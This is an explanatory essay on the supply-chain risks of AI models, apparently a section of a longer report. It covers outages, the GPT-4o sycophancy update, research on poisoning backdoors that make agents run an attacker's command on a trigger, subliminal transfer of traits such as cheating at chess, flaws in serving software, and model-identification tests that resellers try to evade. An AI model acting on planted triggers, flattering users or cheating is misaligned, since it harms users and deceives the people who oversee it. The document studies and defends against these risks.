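A hospital that buys two products so that one can back up the other gets little protection if both call the same model, because a single outage can stop both. A model can also get worse in an update, carry behaviour that somebody planted during training, or pick up a trait from another model. The software that runs the model can also have security holes, some much like the one in MSDE 2000.

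### Outages

OpenAI had an outage from 05:32 to 11:54 UTC on 7 October 2026, according to NoCrash's *OpenAI outage on October 7, 2026* (2026). NoCrash says an automated job that calls OpenAI may simply stop producing results, and its owner often learns of the failure from a customer whose report never arrived. NoCrash sells monitoring, so it has an interest in stressing this, but it is probably right about unattended jobs.

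Eight days earlier, Anthropic had confirmed a partial outage of several Claude services (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage*). *Claude Outage Disrupts AI Services, Raises Crypto Concerns* (Jones, 2026) lists Claude.ai, Claude Code, Cowork, the developer console and the API, which other companies' products use to send requests to the model. Products that relied on the API presumably had trouble too, but their customers would not have found them on that list.

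OpenAI's notices have the same gap. *Elevated Errors On API* (2026), posted on 9 November, lists 14 affected components, all of them OpenAI's. The company could hardly list every product built on them, since it does not know them all. A customer who doesn't know which model a failing product uses cannot tell from such a notice whether OpenAI's errors are the cause.

Some invented numbers show what this means for the hospital. Suppose that each product's model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the two products use different providers whose outages are unrelated, both will be down together for

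$$0.005^2 \times 8{,}760 \approx 0.22 \text{ hours}$$

or 13 minutes a year. If they use the same model, both will be down for the full 44 hours. The real advantage of separate providers is probably smaller than this, because customers who leave a failed provider may overload the next one.

Outages are still among the milder faults because they end without any work by the owner and leave nothing behind on the owner's machines. Developers who keep a second provider ready can switch to it, though two products that normally use different models could then end up using the same one.

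### Updates that make a model worse

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

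Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good outage report, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Such a fault is harder to notice than an outage because every request succeeds and no monitoring tool raises an alarm. If an insurer's claims assistant began agreeing with whatever claimants told it, the vendor might find out only from a run of odd decisions. A customer who checked the assistant against a second product built on the same model might be wrongly reassured when the two agreed.

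The update applied to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the episode does not show that other companies' products with embedded models changed that weekend. Providers commonly let developers request a fixed version of a model, and a vendor that requests one avoids sudden changes until the provider retires it. But ChatGPT's model had already had five major updates since its launch, as Willison noted, so a vendor that always takes the newest version has to expect its product to change several times.

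### Planted behaviour

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding documents to the model's training text, much of which developers collect from the public web.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text, as developers do, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

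The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The experiments suggest that the number of documents matters much more than their percentage of the text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would have made large models harder to poison.

The same was true when the team poisoned fine-tuning examples instead. They trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters for companies that build on a model somebody else has adapted, because that person or company could have planted a trigger too.

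But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models read), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model three further rounds of clean training, which turned it into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice.

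The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in normal use | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the first kind of trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first round, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a vendor testing such a model before building on it would have seen nothing wrong.

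A dangerous action seems much harder to plant than gibberish, at least in models this small, so the two studies together do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. The poisoned text in Hu and colleagues' main experiments came to about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. When they cut it to about 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, though they ran that test only once. Products often use models hundreds of times larger. Hu and colleagues expect those to be at least as vulnerable, because the rates rose with model size in every setup, but they lacked the resources to check.

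Fine-tuning by a model's users has had mixed results against backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept more than 99%.

The three teams' results show that a company adapting an open-weight model should not count on its own training to remove a backdoor. The teams planted the backdoors themselves, so the results are not evidence that any product on sale has one.

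An attacker may not need to plant a weakness if the models behind several products already share one. Wording that gets around one model's safeguards may also work on others with similar training. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* is about this risk.

### Traits that pass between related models

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can pass on the first model's faults along with its useful skills. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same base model, the student, on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the effect did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models, such as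 GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on traits more troubling than a liking for owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on number sequences from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the women's names the teacher had learned, and never on prompts with men's names or no name. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Numbers from teachers that had not been steered towards cheating did not have this effect.

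The team also confirmed that the base model mattered, at least for one skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and used its answers to unrelated questions to train Nemotron, a model from another family. Nemotron's accuracy at counting letters stayed at about 9.5%, whereas training it directly on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

A shared base now looks helpful but not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked mostly with small models whose full training history they knew. For each trained student, they checked whether its liking for an animal exceeded that of every comparison student:

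| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every comparison | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same design, but different starting parameters and order of training text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

These figures are for students trained only on numbers the teacher generated. When students were also trained on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers who distil their own models have those probabilities, but an outsider who sends questions to a hosted model may not get them, so accidental inheritance between rival companies' models should be less likely.

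Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is reliable. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the strength of the effect depended on the size of the add-on, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The title is too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get the effect by training all the parameters. But their model had only 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues used models with several billion.

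More important for products, the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model given the same system prompt as in training named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal. With an empty system prompt, that fell to 12.9%, not much above its starting rate of 8.9%. Vendors write their own system prompts, so two products with the same inherited trait could behave quite differently.

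None of this is a known fault in a real product. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer can happen, but not how much it matters in commercial training. Still, the experiments weaken the common safeguard of checking training data for objectionable content. A company may find only numbers, or harmless answers to harmless questions, and its model may still pick up a fault from the model that wrote them.

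### Flaws in the software around the model

The closest match to the flaw in MSDE 2000 is a flaw in the serving program rather than in the model itself. Using a model requires a serving program to load the parameters, accept requests and return the answers, and this program can have the same kinds of security hole as any other server.

In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. The program received messages over a network connection and unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run instructions in the data it unpacks, so anyone who could reach an unprotected connection could run code on the machine. Slammer exploited the same basic mistake, in which a program executed code from a stranger's message. Meta soon replaced pickle with a format that holds only data, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*.

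Oligo then found the same or nearly the same code in other companies' serving programs. Developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November of that year that the problem had affected software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Several of the programs have their own entry, or CVE number, in the public catalogue of software flaws. DigiconAsia gives these details:

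| Program | Catalogue entry | Severity out of 10 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 9.3 | Version 0.0.41 |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 | Version 0.18.2 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | Older engine, V0, still vulnerable |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Not given | Fixed after disclosure |

The severity scores are uncertain. The Hacker News gives two for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, which could reasonably have led people to different decisions about how urgently to install the fix.

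This case is worse than MSDE 2000 in one respect. Every copy of MSDE contained Microsoft's own file, so Microsoft could write one repair and, in principle, one search could find all the copies. Here each project had copied the code into its own. Meta's fix did not repair Nvidia's program, and an owner who searched a software bill of materials for Llama Stack would not have found vLLM, because these lists usually name whole packages, not code copied into them.

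It is milder in another respect. When a product calls a hosted model, the provider runs the serving program and can patch it. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines must make the repair themselves, but they at least had to choose and install a serving program. A buyer whose product arrives with a model and a serving program already inside is in much the same position as Kaseya's customers were in 2003.

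The damage an attack could do depends on how many of these connections strangers can reach. According to the calculation for Slammer, a fast worm needs only about 20,000 reachable machines. A well-run company would keep the connection on an internal network, but many owners of MSDE 2000 did not know that their connection was open.

### Who can repair what

When a fault comes to light, the people who can repair it depend on where the model runs:

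| Fault | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a vendor's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Provider restores service; vendor may switch to another provider | Vendor repairs its own servers |
| Bad update | Provider withdraws it for everyone | Vendor goes back to the old copy |
| Planted behaviour or inherited trait | Provider retrains or replaces the model | Each vendor retrains or replaces its copy |
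| Flaw in the serving software | Provider installs the patch | Each vendor installs the patch |

The great advantage of a hosted model is that its provider can repair it even for owners of products that use it who have never heard of it. OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update after three days, and users got the earlier version back without installing anything. Slammer's victims had 185 days to install a patch before the attack, but at least 75,000 machines still lacked it. If MSDE 2000 had run on Microsoft's computers, Microsoft could have added the missing length check in July 2002 and protected every payroll program and telephone system that used the engine at once.

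The same power let OpenAI spread the fault. A central repair can also do damage. Suppose a claims program reads the amount payable from the last line of the model's answer. If the provider retrains the model to remove an unrelated fault, and the model starts ending its answers with a polite sentence, the program may read the wrong figure or none. Best Software's accounting customers had a similar experience with Service Pack 3 in 2003, but an owner who had heard of the problem could decline to install the service pack. With a hosted model, the vendor can usually only delay the change until the provider retires the old version, and the owner may have no say.

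A vendor's copy of an open-weight model stays the same whatever the model's developer does, so neither a bad update nor a repair can reach it without the vendor's help. The developer can publish a better version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them.

Replacing a copy of a model can also take more work than replacing MSDE's faulty file. Microsoft could repair the engine without touching the application around it. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a vendor that installs the developer's new version loses its own improvements. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the product again. DoorDash's estimate of six months for one embedded model gives an idea of the work involved, and Cursor would presumably have to repeat much of its training for Composer 2.

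The work then multiplies with the number of descendants. Each base model has about 600 on average, and some of those have descendants of their own. A company at the bottom of such a chain has to wait for everyone above it to finish, unless it starts again from a clean base.

### What retraining and filters can remove

Retraining can weaken a planted behaviour, but it is hard to tell when the behaviour is gone. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors survived three rounds of clean training almost intact. The two studies used different models and behaviours and introduced the poison at different stages, so neither shows what would happen to a particular commercial model.

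Testing is a poor guide to whether the repair has worked, because a vendor that doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary prompts and see nothing. Even knowing it may not be enough. Take the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with 2,500 documents, which worked on 1.4% of prompts. A tester who tried 50 different prompts with the right trigger, 32 times each, would have a

$$(1-0.014)^{50} \approx 0.49$$

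or 49%, chance of never seeing it.

A developer can also filter the training text. This helps, but the filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document, because an attack needs so few. If an attacker publishes 2,500 poisoned documents and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to plant the gibberish. Hu and colleagues add that poisoned text can read like ordinary prose, which leaves a filter little to detect. Filtering seems even less promising against inherited traits, since the number sequences that carried them contained nothing a reader would object to.

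Filters on what a finished product does are more useful. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, giving it as few rights as possible, keeping it in an isolated part of the machine and asking a person to confirm risky steps. None of these measures requires knowing the trigger or which model is inside. Like closing port 1434 in 2003, they limit what an unknown component can do. An owner can apply some of them without the vendor's help, for example by giving an AI assistant an account that cannot delete records.

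Such limits do little about bad answers. No rule about commands would have stopped GPT-4o from encouraging a user's anger. A filter that judges every answer may use a model with the same fault.

### How a model flaw differs from Slammer's

Slammer took about three minutes to reach its peak because each infected machine had to search for others. An outage or a bad update at a hosted provider can affect products faster than any worm because they all already depend on the same service, but it does not spread beyond them. A bad answer from a hosted model does not normally infect the customer's network or knock out neighbours who never used the model, as Slammer did in South Korea. The flaws in serving software are the exception, because they let a message run code on the machine that receives it, which a worm could exploit.

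The flaw in MSDE 2000 also had an exact repair. Microsoft limited the length of one input, and a machine with the right version of one file was safe from Slammer. A model that flatters people or hides a backdoor has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of parameters together, and retraining changes how likely the behaviour is but doesn't prove that it has gone.

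Slammer's 376 bytes worked on essentially every vulnerable copy of the database engine they reached, whichever product had installed it. Flaws in AI models are less uniform. The same model may behave badly in one product and well in another because the vendors gave it different instructions, trained it further or filtered its answers. A single attack is therefore less likely to work on every product built on a model. Warnings are also harder to act on, because a vendor that learns of a flaw in its base model can't rely on tests of another company's product and has to check whether its own version is affected.

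For owners of products that call hosted models, the AI case is probably milder than Slammer on balance. The failures seen so far have lasted hours or days, and the provider could end them without the owner's knowledge. That depends largely on someone noticing the fault, though. Slammer was so disruptive that network operators were blocking it within an hour, while a model that gives slightly worse advice, or waits for a trigger, might go unnoticed for months.

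Open-weight models are harder to repair because vendors have to replace their copies one at a time, as they did with MSDE 2000, and some vendors will have gone out of business or lost track of what they used. Even those that replace their copies may not be sure the repair worked. The harm is more speculative than Slammer's, which stopped cash machines and hospital networks, because the evidence for planted and inherited behaviour comes from experiments. The flaws in serving software are the least speculative part of the problem, since they were in widely used programs and allowed an attacker to run code. Their repair depended on each operator knowing which program it ran.

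## How a buyer can find out which model a product runs

A buyer who wants to know which model a product runs can test the product, ask the vendor for a list of components, or rely on a law that requires the vendor to disclose the model. Asking the product proves little, because the vendor can use the system prompt to make it give any name. Tests work best for checking an existing claim that a service runs a particular model, and buyers of finished products often have no such claim to check.

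### Comparing answers with those of a known model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. A tester therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a way to do this using only the text of the answers.

The tester first picks some prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for the model to continue. The tester sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to a trusted copy of the model that the service is supposed to run. The next step is to take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match. The distance between the two sets of answers is

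$$D = S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$$

where $S_{AA}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, $S_{BB}$ the average between two from the service, and $S_{AB}$ the average between one of each. Suppose these averages are 12, 13 and 9. The distance is then 12 + 13 − 18 = 7. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

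Chance alone also produces small distances. To judge whether 7 is too large to be chance, the tester can repeatedly mix all the answers, deal them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of these random deals give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy. This rule sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

Some providers store a model's parameters less precisely to save money, or add a hidden statistical mark to the text it generates. The test's median detection rate for such changes was 77.4%. It detected every swap to a different model, except swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, of which it detected about three quarters.

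In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. At 11 of them, the answers differed measurably from those of the model Meta had published. Some differed as much as a completely different model's would have, but the test cannot show whether a provider had swapped the model, compressed it or set it up wrongly. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection, and its published code lets others repeat the test.

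Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the suspected model and control over what the tested model receives. A company that rents Llama from a hosting firm has both. The buyer of a claims program does not control the prompt, because the program adds its own instructions, so its answers would probably differ from those of every trusted copy, including a copy of the model it runs.

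### Tracing an adapted model to its base

Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. Gao and colleagues' test usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples. That helps catch undisclosed changes, but a product built on a fine-tuned Llama would fail a comparison with the original Llama, even if the buyer was checking for Llama.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model descends from another. The test sends the same short random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records only the first token of each reply. If the suspect's tokens match the parent's significantly more often than they match any control's, the test classifies the two models as related. In trials on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 3,000 prompts per model,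 the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real.

Two medical models may often agree simply because both are about medicine, so the test needs controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships the test declared in the more varied of the two collections were real. Sending more prompts helped the test find more parents, but it also began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so they were far smaller than those in many commercial products.

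Even a difference in prompt format can make this test fail. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) found in *Stemma* that it did no better than chance when the parent received plain text and many of the suspects received the same text in a chat format. Their own method uses multiple-choice questions to find wrong answers that the parent gives reliably and an unrelated model seldom gives. Across 770 pairs of models, it identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones.

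Stemma needs the parent's internal probabilities, which the providers of hosted models often withhold. Its questions also come mostly from a public test, so a vendor could train a model to answer them differently. The paper advises against accusing anyone based on its scores alone.

### Testing a finished product

In a finished product, a system prompt changes the model's answers, and filters may reject the test questions. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) measured both effects. It put 12 models behind 18 system prompts, such as those of a shopping assistant and a medical adviser, and tested whether several methods could pick the right model from 27 candidates. Gao and colleagues' test, which was not designed for this task, ranked the right model first in only 7.5% of cases. A filter against off-topic questions rejected 399 of the 450 questions the test would have sent.

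AdaptPrint has another model write questions about the product's subject, so a shopping assistant might get a question about choosing between two products. It puts the same questions to every candidate model and compares the answers. It then gives each candidate the first part of the product's answer and checks how closely the candidate's continuation resembles the rest. This works because a model tends to assign a high probability to text it wrote, and will often continue that text in much the same way without the hidden system prompt. Finally, AdaptPrint asks a follow-up question.

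AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases when it began with three starting questions, and it cost about four cents per product. The off-topic filter rejected 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions.

The method did somewhat worse on fine-tuned models, ranking the correct base model first in eight of 12 trials with two adapted versions of Llama. It assumes that one model answers every query, so the result could be wrong for a product that routes queries to different models. The right model also has to be among the candidates. Li and colleagues added a rule for answering "none of these" when the two best candidates score almost the same, but a stricter rule also discards more correct answers. They demonstrated the method on one real product, a programming chatbot that publicly named its model, and the method identified that model correctly.

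### Resellers that substitute models

Resellers are easier to test because they advertise a particular model and the customer writes the prompt. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer it. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Answers from 11 of the endpoints looked more like those of a different model than the one advertised.

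They also checked their tools on six endpoints they had set up themselves. The tool that identifies the model raised false alarms in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test raised false alarms in 4.67% of trials and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

Two of the 11 mismatches are puzzling. GPT-5 from two of the resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only about two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which a model that small could hardly do. The tool may have named the wrong substitute, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B.

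Substitution is much harder to catch when a service uses a different model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined services that do this for 10% of their answers, using 200 requests per audit. Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to tolerate the varied settings that honest providers use, detected none of these substitutions. TokenRhythm's test first corrects for differences that affect all the answers alike, then counts the individual answers that still look odd. It caught the main substitute models in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the models and the length of the answers. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at 26 apparently honest endpoints. The test works only if the advertised model's parameters are public.

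*KBF* (2026) avoids that requirement by comparing the reseller's service with the developer's own. Its test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. With so few controls, though, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, brought the cost below five cents for the models they priced, using five simple multiple-choice questions and 250 requests. They point out that a hidden prompt or an added search tool can make even the right model fail the test. A dishonest reseller can also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass such checks.

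### False alarms across many products

A low false-alarm rate can still cause a lot of trouble for an organisation that tests many products. Suppose a hospital group owns 200 products that contain AI, and 10 of them run a model with a newly discovered serious flaw. The group uses a test that detects the model 88% of the time, about the rate for Stemma.

| False-alarm rate | Products correctly flagged | Products wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
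|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 | 9.5 | 48% |
| 1% | 8.8 | 1.9 | 82% |

At 5%, more than half of the flagged products don't run the model. Even at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 190 unaffected products is

$$1-0.99^{190} \approx 0.85$$

or 85%. The group could demand stronger evidence for each product. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 200 below 5%, it could set the rate for each one at 0.05/200, or 0.025%. The test would then miss more of the 10 affected products unless the group sent more questions.

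Asking more questions reduces errors caused by chance, but not errors caused by hidden instructions or similar training. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the vendor, but is seldom enough to justify removing the product.

### What an AI bill of materials can show

A vendor can answer the question directly in a software bill of materials. The two main formats record a model's details as follows:

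| What the buyer wants to know | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a component is a model | Type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage" entry |
| Its name, version and supplier | "name", "version", "supplier" | "name", "packageVersion", "suppliedBy" |
| Its base model | "ancestors", under "pedigree" | A "descendantOf" link to another entry |
| Its training data | "datasets", in the model card | A "trainedOn" link to a dataset |

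A CycloneDX file can also list a hosted model as an outside service and name its provider. The base-model row matters most for adapted models such as Cursor's Composer 2, but the formats don't require vendors to fill it in.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials, which add to the elements for ordinary software. They cover models, datasets, software components, providers and licences, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

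CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced the general 2021 list on 29 July. It also applies to AI software, though Australia's cybersecurity centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that AI and hosted software may need extra fields. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations that buy software to request SBOMs. A buyer can cite that advice when asking a vendor for the base model's name, but the vendor can still refuse. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that the G7 elements are voluntary.

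A buyer who knows the correct model name still knows little about how the product behaves. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. They suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. A list naming Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been accurate even though the product was much worse. A list also would not include a planted trigger that the vendor did not know about, and its entry for a hosted model can go out of date when the provider changes the model.

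Lists do make testing easier, because the tester can check one named model instead of searching through every model on the market.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires disclosure mainly between companies. Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own systems. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. It must also give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

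The Act exempts models that have a free and open-source licence and public parameters, unless it classes them as posing a systemic risk. A vendor that builds on a small open-weight model may therefore get only the model card.

A company that adapts a model heavily can become a model provider itself. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Composer 2 would be well above that, but programmers who merely use it would have no right to any documentation Cursor owed under Article 53, which would go to companies building on Composer 2.

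Little of this information reaches the final buyer. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model it uses. Vendors of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must give business customers instructions covering accuracy, known limitations and human oversight, but these instructions need not name the base model. The vendor must record its use of other companies' pre-trained systems in its technical documentation, but it keeps this documentation for regulators. The Cyber Resilience Act treats software bills of materials in much the same way.

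The 2026 amendments grew out of a November 2025 Commission proposal. The proposal would mainly give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system. It kept the duty to inform companies that build on a model and gave final buyers no new right to learn the model's name.

### The search for Claude in contractors' tools

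US military contractors faced this question in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about limits on using Anthropic's model, Claude, for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 25 February the Pentagon asked two large contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude. In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to a US company, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out and that some contractors were already cutting ties.

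In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law unconstitutional, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft advised contractors to list every use of Claude and of tools built on it, including their own direct connections to the model and any use inside other companies' online software, developer tools and AI assistants. Taft also advised them to check their contracts for certifications that continued use of Claude might make false. The advice does not show how well such searches worked.

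Purchase records were the easiest place to start. Axios reported that Boeing's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic. The division was therefore not buying Claude directly from Anthropic at the time, but a supplier's software could still have used it. Kaseya's customers had the same problem in 2003. Records also miss tools that staff adopt informally, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI's Emerging Vendor Risks* gives as one reason companies struggle to find out where they use AI.

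A contractor could also check its network for connections to Anthropic, which would reveal a program on its own machines that called Claude directly. But if the program sent requests to the vendor's servers, and those servers called Claude, the contractor would see only a connection to the vendor.

Proving that Claude was absent would have been harder still. Even the best tests miss some products, and a router might send Claude only a few requests. A contractor certifying that none of its tools used Claude would mostly have had to trust its suppliers' answers, and those suppliers would have had to trust their own suppliers. The search also used up part of the six months, and DoorDash thought it might need that long just to replace one model.
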